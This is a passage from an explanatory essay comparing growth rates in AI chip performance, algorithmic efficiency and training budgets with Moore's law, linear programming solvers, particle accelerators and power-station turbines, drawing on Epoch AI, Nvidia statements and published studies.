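| Speed per chip, as number formats shrank | since 2015 | 1.6 |
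| Speed per chip, 16-bit numbers | long-term trend | 1.36 |
| Performance per dollar, across chip generations | since the early 2010s | 1.32 |
| Performance per dollar, average purchase | 2023–2025 | 1.49 |
| Performance per watt, leading chips | long-term trend | 1.29 to 1.40 |

The figure for 16-bit speed comes from Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, which also reports a similar trend at 32 bits. Both trends are close to the growth factor of 1.33 a year for Dally's own chips, compared with 1.41 a year under Moore's law.

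Performance per watt is given as a range because Epoch AI's figures conflict. It reports that efficiency grows 40% a year and doubles every 2.7 years, but at 40% a year efficiency would double in 2.1 years, and doubling every 2.7 years means growth of 29% a year. One of its examples favours the lower rate, since the B200 (2024) does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 (2020), a gain of about 32% a year. Both rates are below the 56% a year that Koomey found for computers in the 20th century.

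The newest estimate of performance per dollar deserves the most attention because it reflects what companies bought. Epoch AI divides the combined performance of all AI chips sold in a quarter by the inflation-adjusted amount spent on them. It measures performance as the chips' operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number they process, so that a chip doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score.

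On this measure, performance per dollar grew 49% a year between early 2023 and late 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 36% to 66%. It grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved from the H100 to Blackwell. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives growth of 40% a year, lower than the 49% from the fitted curve. The period includes only one change of chip generation, so it is too short to show that the long-term growth rate of about 30% a year has risen permanently.

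The adjustment for precision is also incomplete. On a scale where an H100 scores 1, the GB200 scores 1.76 and the GB300, the later Blackwell model, scores 2.33. By Nvidia's specifications, the GB300 is 1.5 times as fast as the GB200 at 4 bits but no faster at 8. At 8 bits, the GB300 would score about 1.55, and the growth factor between the first and last quarters would fall from 1.40 to about 1.3. Companies spent more on the GB300 than on all other AI chips combined in late 2025, so the latest surge depends heavily on 4-bit arithmetic.

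Profit margins also affect the results. Google's TPU v6e scores 5.88, two and a half times as much as Nvidia's GB300. Some of the difference is Nvidia's profit, because Epoch AI prices the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners and Nvidia's chips at what customers pay.

### One generation measured several ways

Honest figures for the same chip can differ widely, as Nvidia's Rubin generation shows. Huang compared Rubin with Blackwell at CES, and Mint's *Nvidia unveils faster AI chips sooner than expected* reports the company's claims about cost. Blackwell's GB200 began selling in volume in late 2024, and Nvidia planned to sell Rubin from the second half of 2026, so the yearly improvement factors below assume a two-year gap.

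| Measure | Rubin relative to Blackwell | Growth factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per GPU | 1.6× | 1.26 |
| Peak training speed per watt | 1.75× | 1.32 |
| Peak inference speed per watt | 2.5× | 1.58 |
| Peak training speed | 3.5× | 1.87 |
| Peak inference speed | 5× | 2.24 |
| Inference per dollar, as Nvidia claims | 10× | 3.16 |

Training is building a model, and inference is running it. The two per-watt figures rely on Huang's statement that a Rubin system uses twice as much power as its predecessor. Rubin improves inference per dollar tenfold, but its improvement in training per watt falls short of a doubling every two years.

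To show the size of the gain, Huang said that a chip with 1.6 times as many transistors, each doing perhaps 25% more work, could at best be twice as fast. He credits most of the gain beyond that to a circuit called NVFP4, which uses 4-bit numbers where a model can work acceptably with them and higher precision where it can't. RTÉ notes that this depends on a proprietary format, which Nvidia hopes the rest of the industry will adopt. Work that needs 16-bit numbers throughout doesn't benefit from NVFP4.

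Nvidia's fivefold figure also depends on comparing Rubin with the GB200. Rubin's peak inference speed is only 3.3 times that of the GB300, which was already on sale when Huang spoke.

Larger ratios come from comparing whole racks of linked chips on a chosen task. At Nvidia's March 2026 conference, Huang compared Blackwell racks with the older H200, but accounts of his figures differ. Dolphin Research says he claimed 35 times as much output per watt, and that tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis found 50 times. 3DTested's *Nvidia GTC 2026 keynote live blog* (2026) reports 50 times the performance per watt and a 35-fold fall in cost. In both accounts, Huang said Moore's law would have given about 1.5 times.

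Chip specifications explain only a small part of a 35-fold gain. In its fastest number format, a GB300 does about 7.6 times as many operations per second as an H200 and uses twice the power, so it does 3.8 times as many per watt. The remaining factor of about nine comes from memory, connections between chips, software and the choice of test. Large models don't fit on one chip, so the chips constantly exchange data. Fast links connect eight chips in an H200 server and 72 in a Blackwell rack.

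The required speed of response also affects the ratio. An operator can serve many users slowly or a few users quickly, and older systems lose most of their output when each user needs fast replies. Suppose an old system produces 100 units of text at a slow setting and 2 at a fast one, while a new system produces 400 and 80. The new system then produces 4 times as much text at the slow setting and 40 times as much at the fast one. The higher ratio applies only to customers who need the fast setting.

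### Marketing and delivered performance

Joel Hruska argued in ExtremeTech in 2020 that Huang's law does not exist, because Nvidia's gains depend on the shrinking of transistors described by Moore's law. He also thought it too early to call a few years of data a law. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Outlines Jensen 'Huang's Law' of Computing* (2023) raises a related doubt, that human ingenuity seems too unpredictable to base a law on. Dally's breakdown gives some support to both the argument about transistors and the doubts about calling the trend a law. The 11-fold rise in transistors contributed more than the factor of 2.5 suggests, and the two largest causes were redesigns that engineers cannot repeat at the same scale.

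More recently, Lockwood (2026) objected in *GTC 2026 recap* that Nvidia's preferred measure, output per gigawatt of electricity, ignores the cost of building the data centre. He estimates that cost at about $10 billion per gigawatt for Blackwell and suggests that Rubin might cost nearly five times as much per watt if Nvidia prices it by its value to customers. At CES, Huang himself gave the example of a gigawatt data centre costing $50 billion.

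Nvidia replies that customers buy a system's output, not its arithmetic. In a talk transcribed by Andy730 (*英伟达副总裁Ian Buck：从 Vera Rubin 平台看 Agentic AI 时代的算力演进*), Nvidia vice president Ian Buck says the best way to make AI cheaper is to raise performance 10- to 30-fold with each generation, rather than cut chip prices. He focuses on how many tokens (the pieces of text that language models process) a data centre produces per megawatt. That measure is reasonable for a company that has a fixed supply of electricity and wants to sell as much AI as possible.

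How much customers benefit from a new system depends on how much its output rises relative to the cost of owning and running it. A system that produces 10 times as many tokens at 5 times the cost halves the cost per token. In the past, chip performance has risen much faster than price. Epoch AI finds that from the P100 of 2016 to the GB300, the price rose 5.5-fold after inflation while performance rose about 200-fold, so performance per dollar rose about 37-fold, or 49% a year.

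There is also independent evidence that peak arithmetic understates what recent systems deliver. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* describes tests that run real models on hardware from different makers, including a task that imitates a coding assistant. Epoch AI has developed an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so useful capacity per unit of computation rose about 1.8-fold. That supports Buck's argument, but the increase is much smaller than the ratios in Nvidia's presentations, and because it covers only one year, it may reflect a one-time gain from linking chips into racks.

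### Comparing chips with Moore's law on equal terms

Moore's law is about the number of transistors on a chip, so the nearest equivalent for AI chips is the speed of one chip at constant precision. That speed has grown by a factor of 1.36 a year, slightly slower than Moore's 1.41 but slightly faster than the transistor count of Nvidia's own chips. The count rose from 7.1 billion in the K20X to 208 billion in Blackwell 12 years later, a factor of 1.33 a year, and some of that increase came from using two dies.

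Measured per dollar, AI chips have improved more slowly than earlier computing hardware did. AI computation per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.3 a year over the long term and 1.4 to 1.5 a year recently. Transistors per dollar grew by a factor of 1.65 a year over the 38 years that Lafond and colleagues studied, and Nordhaus found that computation per dollar on ordinary computers grew by a factor of 1.84 a year from 1995 to 2006.

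AI chips are improving quickly compared with ordinary processors, whose computation per dollar has grown by a factor of only 1.03 a year since 2015. Epoch AI's long-term rate for AI hardware (k = 0.28) is also higher than the estimates for at least 82.7% of the 1,757 patent domains, so the yearly factor of 1.21 used in that comparison may understate AI hardware's progress. But computing has improved this fast before. The yearly doubling in Huang's law appears only when the count includes gains from shorter number formats, larger chips and higher power.

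## Gains from better algorithms

Even without faster chips, developers can train a model with fewer operations by changing the network's design, the way it learns or the data it learns from. Researchers measure this gain in algorithmic efficiency by fixing a result, such as a certain accuracy on a test, and tracking the least training compute needed to reach it.

### AlexNet and its successors

In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI applied this method to AlexNet, the image-recognition network that Huang used to show off Nvidia's chips. They trained later networks, mostly from open-source code, until each matched AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. By 2019 the most efficient one needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. The compute required had halved every 16 months, so efficiency grew by a factor of 1.68 a year (k = 0.52). Moore's law would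 have given only an 11-fold gain over the same period.

Hernandez and Brown compared this with DNA sequencing, which had doubled in efficiency every 10 months (a factor of 2.30 a year), transistor density, which had doubled every two years (1.41), and solar energy, every six years (1.12). Algorithms for recognising images had therefore improved faster than chips but more slowly than sequencing in its best years. The comparison is slightly uneven because the cost of sequencing a genome includes wages and machines, while the AlexNet figure covers only the final training run. It leaves out the compute for the long automated searches that produced the designs of some newer networks.

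*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites this work and a later study by Erdil and Besiroglu as evidence that the compute needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy fell 3-fold a year. At that rate, it would have fallen about 2,200-fold in seven years, rather than the 44-fold found in the earlier work. Erdil and Besiroglu found that compute requirements halved every nine months, which is a factor of 2.5 a year.

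OpenAI also found much faster gains over shorter periods. After three years, a new design for translation software matched an older one with 1/61 of the compute, a gain of 3.9 times a year. After one year, a program that plays the board game Go matched its predecessor with 1/8 of the compute. For the video game Dota 2, the saving was fivefold in three months, which would be 625-fold if it continued for a year. The first team to reach a goal often uses more compute than it needs, and later teams cut the excess. Estimates that start just after a first success therefore tend to be high.

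### Language models up to 2023

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, worked mostly from published results instead of new training runs. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 that researchers had tested on the same Wikipedia and newspaper texts, and started from a formula that relates a model's error to its size and training data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

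Here L is the error in predicting the next piece of text, N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text and E is the error that would remain however large N and D became. A, B, α and β are constants. They assumed that better methods have the same effect as steady yearly percentage increases in N and D. Training takes roughly 6ND operations, so the k for parameters and the k for data add up to the k for compute.

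By this method, the compute needed for a fixed error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Efficiency therefore grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.4. Earlier sections rounded this Epoch AI estimate to 2.8. Extended from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a 22,000-fold gain, or 3 times a year, but the data include no direct example of even a 10,000-fold gain.

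New methods and larger budgets arrived together, so it is hard to tell from the formula how much each contributed. The formula also can't separate the effect of better training text from that of better use of the same text. The second problem was smaller for AlexNet, because the rules of OpenAI's benchmark allowed no training images from outside ImageNet.

### Estimates since 2025

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced prediction error with test scores. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale, the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and related it to training compute:

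c = s·ln(F) + b

A model's capability score can be written as c = s ln(F) + b, where F is its training compute, s is the score gained each time compute grows by a factor of e, and b is the quality of its methods. Models within a generation of Meta's Llama share the same methods and differ mainly in size, so comparing them shows the effect of compute. Across three generations, s averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. Getting the same rise from compute alone would take exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times as much compute each year, which gives a yearly growth factor of about 6 (k = 1.8).

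The result is very sensitive to s, which is estimated from only four models in each generation. Using Llama 2 gives a growth factor of 4, and using Llama 3.1 gives 20. The full range is 1 to 50, where 1 means no progress. The central estimate of 6 is therefore weak evidence that algorithms now improve faster than the 2024 study found.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, gives a much higher range of 16 to 60 times a year for what it calls catch-up progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower figure of 2.5 times a year, based on a 700-fold fall by 2026 in the training time needed to match the prediction error of GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

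They credit the whole 700-fold fall to algorithms but cite no source for it, and training time also falls when chips get faster. Chip speed with 16-bit numbers has grown by a factor of 1.36 a year. If the 700-fold figure includes gains of that size, algorithms account for a factor of about 80, or 1.9 a year. Cunningham and colleagues use the 2024 estimate, a factor of 3 a year, for their own calculations. They also list estimates of 3.5 and 10 a year for the "entire stack", which covers more than the initial training on text.

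### Catching up with a known result

Estimates differ partly because there are two ways to choose the models. One is to follow the most capable model at each date and estimate how much of its lead over earlier models came from better methods. The other is to take a level that some model has already reached and find the later model that reaches it with the least compute, which measures catch-up progress. The most capable models are not always the most efficient. When *A Rosetta Stone* follows the most efficient models (those with the highest b) instead of those with the highest scores, its central estimate rises from 6 a year to 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

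Catch-up progress is the closer match for most of the older series. The price of solar panels, for example, tracks the cost of a watt of capacity that manufacturers already know how to make. But the solar series covers decades, while recent AI capabilities have existed for only a few years, when savings tend to be largest. Even at MIRI's lower rate of 16-fold a year, seven years of catching up would cut the compute about 270 million-fold, whereas the AlexNet and GPT-2 records, which each cover about seven years, show falls of only 44-fold and 700-fold.

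Distillation can make catching up with a larger model appear to take less compute than it did. Developers distil a model by training it on a larger model's output, which usually improves it more than the same amount of ordinary text would. Suppose the large model took 100 units of compute to train and the small one matches it after 1 unit. Counting only the small model's training gives a 100-fold gain, although the two together took 101 units. Users do benefit from the small model, and developers can use one large model to train many small ones, but nobody could have made the small model this way without training the large one first. For this reason, *A Rosetta Stone* excludes the models that developers have disclosed as distilled.

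Test scores can also rise because a model does more computation when it answers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that training models to reason step by step was worth up to 10 times the initial training compute, but each answer then takes much more computation. Dividing capability by training compute includes the gain but not this extra computation, which may help explain why estimates from test scores exceed those from prediction error.

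### Better data

Many gains that researchers attribute to algorithms may come from better training data. The AI researcher Beren Millidge, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, argues that most of them do. Experiments suggest that data has a large effect, though perhaps not a dominant one. Gundlach and colleagues describe a large study of training sets in which the researchers claimed a 10-fold saving in compute for their own collection of web text. Most of the older web collections in that study were within a factor of three of one another.

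Developers can probably make the gain from filtering web text only once, as Cunningham and colleagues point out. They think the supply of data for later training, such as practice tasks with checkable answers, can grow more easily, and that AI systems could help produce it. However, such data cost money. If a developer halves the compute it needs by paying experts to write examples, measured algorithmic efficiency doubles regardless of the total cost.

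### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They took a small Transformer, removed well-known improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than half. Multiplied together, the separate savings came to 21.7-fold over an LSTM, the type of network that was standard for language before the Transformer. The actual saving with all of them in place was 7.9-fold, so their effects partly overlap. Adding published estimates for better data and other innovations raises the total to about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

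The explanation they propose is that a Transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows with the amount of compute. In both designs, the error above the unavoidable minimum falls as a power of training compute F, but the exponent is larger for the Transformer. Call the exponents p for the LSTM and q for the Transformer. An LSTM that matches a Transformer trained with F operations needs compute proportional to F^(q/p), so the Transformer saves a factor of

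G ∝ F^(q/p − 1)

If q is a third larger than p, the factor by which the invention reduces compute grows with the cube root of the developer's compute budget. With a thousand times the budget, that factor is ten times as large. In the experiments, the Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at a high error to 29-fold at a lower one.

Extending these curves to the training budgets of notable models in 2023 gives the following gains.

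| Source of the gain | Factor at 2023 budgets | Grows with scale? |
|---|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to Transformers | 352 | Yes |
| Better balance between model size and amount of training data | 3.7 | Yes |
| All other improvements studied | 2.6 | Hardly |
| Together | about 3,360 | |

The total gain from 2012 to 2023 works out to a factor of 2.1 a year. A 22,000-fold gain over the same period would be a factor of 2.5 a year, so the experiments account for most of the trend. That result relies on a long extrapolation, since the largest Transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. With about 10^16 operations, a tiny amount of computation by current standards, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of only 20-fold, or a factor of 1.3 a year, which is slower than Moore's law.

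The result also challenges the view that progress is steady. Genewein and colleagues attribute efficiency gains largely to many small changes, whereas in this reconstruction a single design change accounts for 72% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The rest of the trend may come from rising budgets. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. When training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, that growth alone increases these models' advantage over LSTMs by 63% a year, without any new invention. Their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at about twofold.

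GPT-2, however, was already a Transformer, so the switch from LSTMs did not contribute to the 700-fold fall since 2019. The other two factors in the table multiply to less than 10. If the 700-fold figure is right, most of the fall must come from better data, faster chips or methods that the experiments did not cover, including those invented after 2023.

A dependence on scale would also matter if compute budgets stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals min(A, T)·T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A above 100 has no effect unless T also grows. They add that researchers may have found methods suited to large budgets because budgets were growing. If compute became scarce, researchers would have more reason to look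 for methods that work well with less of it.

### Algorithms outside AI

Gains in older algorithms also depend on scale. A simple way to sort a list of n items takes about n² steps, and a better one takes about n·log2(n). The better method is 100 times as fast for a thousand items and 50,000 times as fast for a million. Sorting is easier to study than AI because the length of the list exactly measures how hard the task is.

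In a 2021 survey of more than 100 families of algorithms, Sherry and Thompson found that many had stagnated while others had improved enormously. For problems of size one million, 30 to 43% of the families had improved faster than hardware, according to Ho and colleagues' summary. Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) covers satisfiability, game playing, factoring, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. She found that gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as those from hardware.

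Satisfiability solvers search for a way to make every part of a logical formula true at once, and engineers use them to check chip designs. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran solvers from 2019 on computers from 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on computers from 2019. The two combinations solved about the same number of problems, so two decades of better algorithms helped about as much as two decades of better hardware. The test used a fixed set of problems, but it counted how many were solved, so it doesn't show how many times faster the solvers became.

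Linear programming, which finds the best plan under a set of linear limits, such as the cheapest way to supply shops from several warehouses, is the clearest precedent for AI's rates of improvement. Ho and colleagues report that Bixby (2012) compared versions of the commercial solver CPLEX and found that they became more than 1,000 times as fast between 1988 and 1995. That is a growth factor of about 2.7 a year, which equals their central estimate for language models and exceeds the 1.92 of optical fibre, the fastest of the 30 measured technologies.

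That pace did not last. Koch and colleagues (2022) found that between about 2001 and 2020 better algorithms made linear programming only 9 times as fast, or a factor of 1.12 a year. For the harder problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers, the gain was 50-fold, or a factor of 1.23 a year. These averages leave out problems that the old solvers could not finish, because no speed ratio can be calculated for them. In one recent collection, 62% of the problems went from taking more than 24 hours to taking an average of 104 seconds. OpenAI's AlexNet figure similarly leaves out the advance that made AlexNet possible, because it measures progress only from AlexNet's success onward.

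The table lists the main series by what each one holds fixed.

| Algorithms | Period | Held fixed | Total gain | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming, CPLEX | 1988–1995 | Problems to solve | over 1,000× | 2.7 |
| Linear programming | 2001–2020 | Problems to solve | 9× | 1.12 |
| Linear programming with whole numbers | 2001–2020 | Problems to solve | 50× | 1.23 |
| Image recognition, AlexNet level | 2012–2019 | Accuracy and source of training images | 44× | 1.7 |
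| Language models, fitted trend | 2012–2023 | Prediction error on the same texts | halving every 8.4 months | 2.7 |
| Language models, from experiments | 2012–2023 | Prediction error, extrapolated to 2023 budgets | 3,360× | 2.1 |
| Language models, GPT-2 level | 2019–2026 | Prediction error; chips may differ | 700× | 2.5 |
| Most capable models, many tests | to 2025 | Combined test score | not given | 6 (1 to 50) |

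The solver and AlexNet rows are the most direct comparisons. In them, AI improved faster than Moore's law but more slowly than linear programming did in its best years. The language-model rows keep the test fixed while the training data change, and their central estimates are no higher than linear programming's best. Only the estimates based on combined scores or catch-up progress are clearly higher, and those can count gains from better data, distillation or extra computation per answer as gains from better algorithms. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, warns against comparing algorithmic efficiency directly with the falling cost of using a model.

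## Growth bought with larger budgets

Better algorithms and better chips explain only part of the growth in AI training. Developers also spend far more on each model than they did a few years ago, and a bigger budget can raise the output of almost any technology without improving it. Effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year, helps to separate the two. Training compute is what a developer spends multiplied by what each dollar buys, so

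E = S·P·A

where E is effective compute, S is spending on the training run, P is price-performance and A is algorithmic efficiency.

Epoch AI finds that training compute for leading language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. Price-performance grows by a factor of about 1.4 a year, so spending accounts for the remaining factor of about 3.6. This is close to Epoch AI's separate estimate that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. Longer runs count as spending here because they use the same chips for more months. The table adds the central estimate for algorithms from the 2024 study of language models.

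| Source of growth | Growth factor | k | Share of total k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending, including longer runs | 3.6 | 1.27 | 49% |
| Price-performance | 1.4 | 0.34 | 13% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2.7 | 0.99 | 38% |
| Effective compute | 13.5 | 2.60 | 100% |

Higher spending therefore accounts for about half of the growth. The share depends mostly on how fast algorithms improve, which is uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone* puts the improvement at 6-fold a year, in which case effective compute grows 30-fold a year and spending accounts for 37% of k. If the improvement is only 2.1-fold, as the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues suggest, effective compute grows 10.5-fold and spending's share is 54%.

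Published estimates fall in the same range. Genewein and colleagues multiply yearly factors of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms to get 11.25, which they round down to 10. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) also get more than 10 a year, from 4.5 for training compute and 3 for algorithms. They multiply this by a further 3 for improvements made after the initial training, such as better prompting and tool use, which brings the total above 30. That last factor is an informal estimate from Anthropic, and part of it comes from using more computation for each answer. Their figure for training compute is also less certain for 2022–2024, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 11.8.

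### A flat budget

If a developer froze its training budget, its training compute would grow by a factor of 1.4 a year, the pace of Moore's law, and its effective compute would grow by a factor of 3.8 (1.4 × 2.7). Over five years, effective compute would grow about 770-fold, compared with about 450,000-fold on the current trend.

A factor of 3.8 is still about twice that of optical fibre, the fastest-improving of the 30 measured technologies. But the formula treats algorithmic efficiency as independent of spending. If better methods save more compute at larger budgets, as the experiments with Transformers suggest, freezing the budget would also slow gains in algorithmic efficiency.

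### More chips and longer runs

Epoch AI has also split the growth of training compute since 2018 into three parts. Each year, the number of chips in a training run grew by a factor of 1.69, the length of the run by 1.53 and the speed of each chip by 1.41. These factors multiply to 3.6, somewhat below the 4.2 that Epoch AI measures directly, because the records for many models lack one of the three figures. By this count, faster chips accounted for only about a quarter of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

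Runs cannot keep getting longer at this rate. Suppose a developer has to finish a model by a fixed date, and a run uses the chips and methods available when it starts. Starting d years before the deadline gives effective compute in proportion to

d·exp(−kd)

where k is the rate at which chips and methods improve. An earlier start gives more time but locks in worse technology. The best choice is d = 1/k, and with the flat-budget k of 1.33 this comes to nine months. Epoch AI likewise expects runs longer than about nine months to be uneconomic, and estimates that the longest runs will reach that length around 2027, with a range from 2025 to 2029. It puts the recent lengthening at a factor of 1.4 a year. Once that stops, training compute will grow by a factor of 3.6 instead of 5, unless developers add chips faster.

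Pilz and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, studied about 500 computing clusters. Between 2019 and 2025, the performance of the leading clusters grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, while their power needs grew by 2.0 and their hardware cost by 1.9. Performance per dollar therefore grew by a factor of only 1.3 a year. In March 2025 the largest cluster, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, had about 200,000 chips, drew about 300 megawatts and had cost about $7 billion. Its successor, Colossus 2, has the capacity of 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Epoch AI.

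Spending across the industry has grown more slowly than spending on the largest training runs. Tom's Hardware reported after the companies' first-quarter results that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta invested about $410 billion in 2025 and planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026. That is an increase by a factor of 1.77. Epoch AI's chip figures suggest a similar rate. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024, while computing power per dollar has recently grown by a factor of 1.49 a year, which implies that spending has grown by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

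The compute used in the largest training runs is thus growing by a factor of 5 a year, while the world's supply of new AI computing power is growing by a factor of 2.5, so the runs' share of that supply doubles every year. At that rate, a run that used 1% of the supply would need 64% of it six years later. Epoch AI notes that leading laboratories have been able to increase their compute faster than the world total because they still use a minority of it. It expects they may hold a much larger share within a few years, after which their compute could grow only as fast as chip production.

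### Particle accelerators

Physicists have been through a similar scale-up. Accelerators collide protons or electrons at high energy, and higher energies can create heavier particles. M. Stanley Livingston, who built the first cyclotron (an early circular accelerator), plotted the beam energy of each new machine against the year it first ran. He found that energy rose tenfold every six years, or 1.47-fold a year, according to beamjockey's *A New Dot on the Livingston Curve* (2009). Palmer and Gallardo's *High Energy Colliders* gives the trend as about 33-fold per decade, or 1.42-fold a year, from 100,000 electronvolts in 1930 to 10^15 at the Tevatron near Chicago in 1988. AI Impacts, a research group that looks for sudden jumps in technology, found no jump in accelerator performance equal to more than ten years of earlier progress (*Historic trends in particle accelerator performance*, 2020).

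The plot's growth resembles Moore's law, but the plot uses a measure that rises faster than collision energy. For modern machines, which collide two beams head-on, it shows the energy a single beam would need to produce the same collision with a stationary target. At high speeds, the energy available in such a collision rises only with the square root of the beam's energy, so the plot's k is about twice the k of collision energy. Tigner (2001), in *Does Accelerator-Based Particle Physics Have a Future?*, reports that collision energy rose almost 100-fold every 25 years, a growth factor of 1.20 a year.

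Even that may overstate the scientific gain. The masses of the known particles are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so *Prospects for Colliders and Collider Physics to the 1 PeV Energy Scale* concludes that exponential growth in energy amounted to linear growth in what physicists could discover. Altman's rule of thumb is that AI has the same relationship to its resources.

Several physicists have estimated how much of the growth came from money or size and how much from better technology.

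| Estimate | Total gain | Bought | From better technology | Share bought, log scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palmer and Gallardo: equivalent beam energy, 1930 to the Large Hadron Collider | 10^12 | 10^6 (cost) | 10^6 | 50% |
| *Future Colliders for Particle Physics*: beam energy, about a century | 10^7 | 30,000 (size) | about 300 | 64% |
| Tigner: collision energy, 40 years | almost 2,000 | about 20 (cost after inflation) | about 100 | 39% |

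The share of growth bought with larger budgets ranges from 39 to 64%, and AI's 49% falls in the middle. These figures are rough. *Accelerators and detectors* (Panofsky and Breidenbach, 1999) puts the fall in cost per unit of equivalent beam energy at about 10,000-fold, a hundredth of the fall that Palmer and Gallardo's numbers imply. The best-documented comparison is between two machines at CERN, the European physics laboratory. *Future Colliders for Particle Physics* (2018) gives a cost, in 2008 Swiss francs, of 60 million per billion electronvolts of collision energy for the Proton Synchrotron of 1959 and 0.3 million for the Large Hadron Collider of 2008. Energy per franc therefore grew 200-fold in 49 years, or by a factor of 1.11 a year.

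Tigner attributes the savings of the 40 years to 2001 largely to a better understanding of beams and to improved materials and manufacturing. The price of superconducting wire, for example, fell more than fivefold after inflation between 1982 and 2001. The Proton Synchrotron already relied on two earlier inventions that had made high energies more affordable. In the 1940s, designers learned to time the electric field so that particles that drifted out of step were brought back into it. In the 1950s, they learned to narrow the beam with magnets that focus it in one direction and then the other, which allowed the magnets to be much smaller. The effect on costs was hard to foresee. Panofsky (1983), in *From Accelerators to Storage Rings to ?*, recalls that the physicist Luis Alvarez predicted the end of circular proton machines because the cost of a cyclotron rose with the cube of its energy,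 while that of a straight accelerator rose only in proportion. His reasoning was sound for the cyclotrons of the time, but new inventions kept the cost of later circular machines from rising so steeply.

By 1983 Panofsky knew of no technology that would lower the cost per unit of collision energy as machines grew. The cost of each existing design rose in proportion to either collision energy or its square. He discussed an estimate of $750 million for a machine of 20 trillion electronvolts (TeV) built on cheap desert land, or about $40 per million electronvolts. He warned that a great leap in energy might be unaffordable if the cost stayed near $500 per million electronvolts. The same machine would then cost $10 billion.

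The United States later began building a machine of that energy, the Superconducting Super Collider, in a planned 87-kilometre ring in Texas. Its backers first put the cost at a little over $4 billion, according to AIP's FYI's *Looking Back* (1993). The Department of Energy estimated $8.25 billion in 1991. Two years later, Congress's auditors put the total above $11 billion in GAO's *Federal Research* (1993). They calculated that limits on yearly funding would add $1.6 to 2.4 billion by prolonging construction. Congress cancelled the project that October, after the federal government and Texas had spent more than $2 billion. The historian Michael Riordan says in Inside Science's *Superconducting Super Collider* (2017) that American funding for the field has been flat or falling since.

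Proton accelerators had not reached their technical limit, which Tigner put at hundreds of TeV, far above the Tevatron's energy of about 1 TeV per beam. Engineers had cut the cost per unit of collision energy about tenfold in 40 years, before adjusting for inflation, but energy had risen so much that the price of a new facility had gone up 200-fold. Higher energies also needed more intense beams, since the interesting collisions become rarer as energy rises. Tigner thought the cancelled collider might well have survived if it had cost about $1 billion.

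Collision energy rose about sevenfold from the Tevatron in 1988 to the LHC's 13 TeV in 2015, or about 8% a year. *Considerations On Energy Frontier Colliders After LHC* (2017) treats the LHC's cost, about $10 billion, as the most the world can afford for one machine. A cost formula in *On the Future High Energy Colliders* (2015), accurate to about 30%, suggests that this cap limits energy less than Panofsky's scaling laws imply. In the formula, the costs of tunnels, accelerating equipment and power supply each rise with the square root of size, so a machine four times as large in every respect costs twice as much. Even so, with a fixed budget, energy stops rising until someone finds a cheaper technology.

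### Power-station turbines

Steam turbines grew larger for most of the twentieth century and, unlike accelerators, earned money. A larger turbine costs less per unit of power because the steel and labour it needs grow more slowly than its output. Under a common engineering rule, cost rises with the 0.6 power of size, so doubling a turbine's size raises its total cost by about 52% and lowers its cost per megawatt by about 24%.

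| Largest unit | Year | Megawatts | Growth factor per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisk Street, Chicago | 1903 | 5 | |
| State Line, Indiana | 1929 | 208 | 1.15 |
| Ravenswood, New York | 1965 | 1,000 | 1.04 |
| Cumberland, Tennessee | 1973 | 1,300 | 1.03 |
| Taishan, China (nuclear) | 2018 | about 1,750 | 1.01 |

The first three units were each the largest of their time. State Line kept its record for 25 years because American utilities had little need for larger machines during the Depression and then had to wait until the war ended. Units began to get larger again in the 1950s, when American electricity use was rising about 7% a year.

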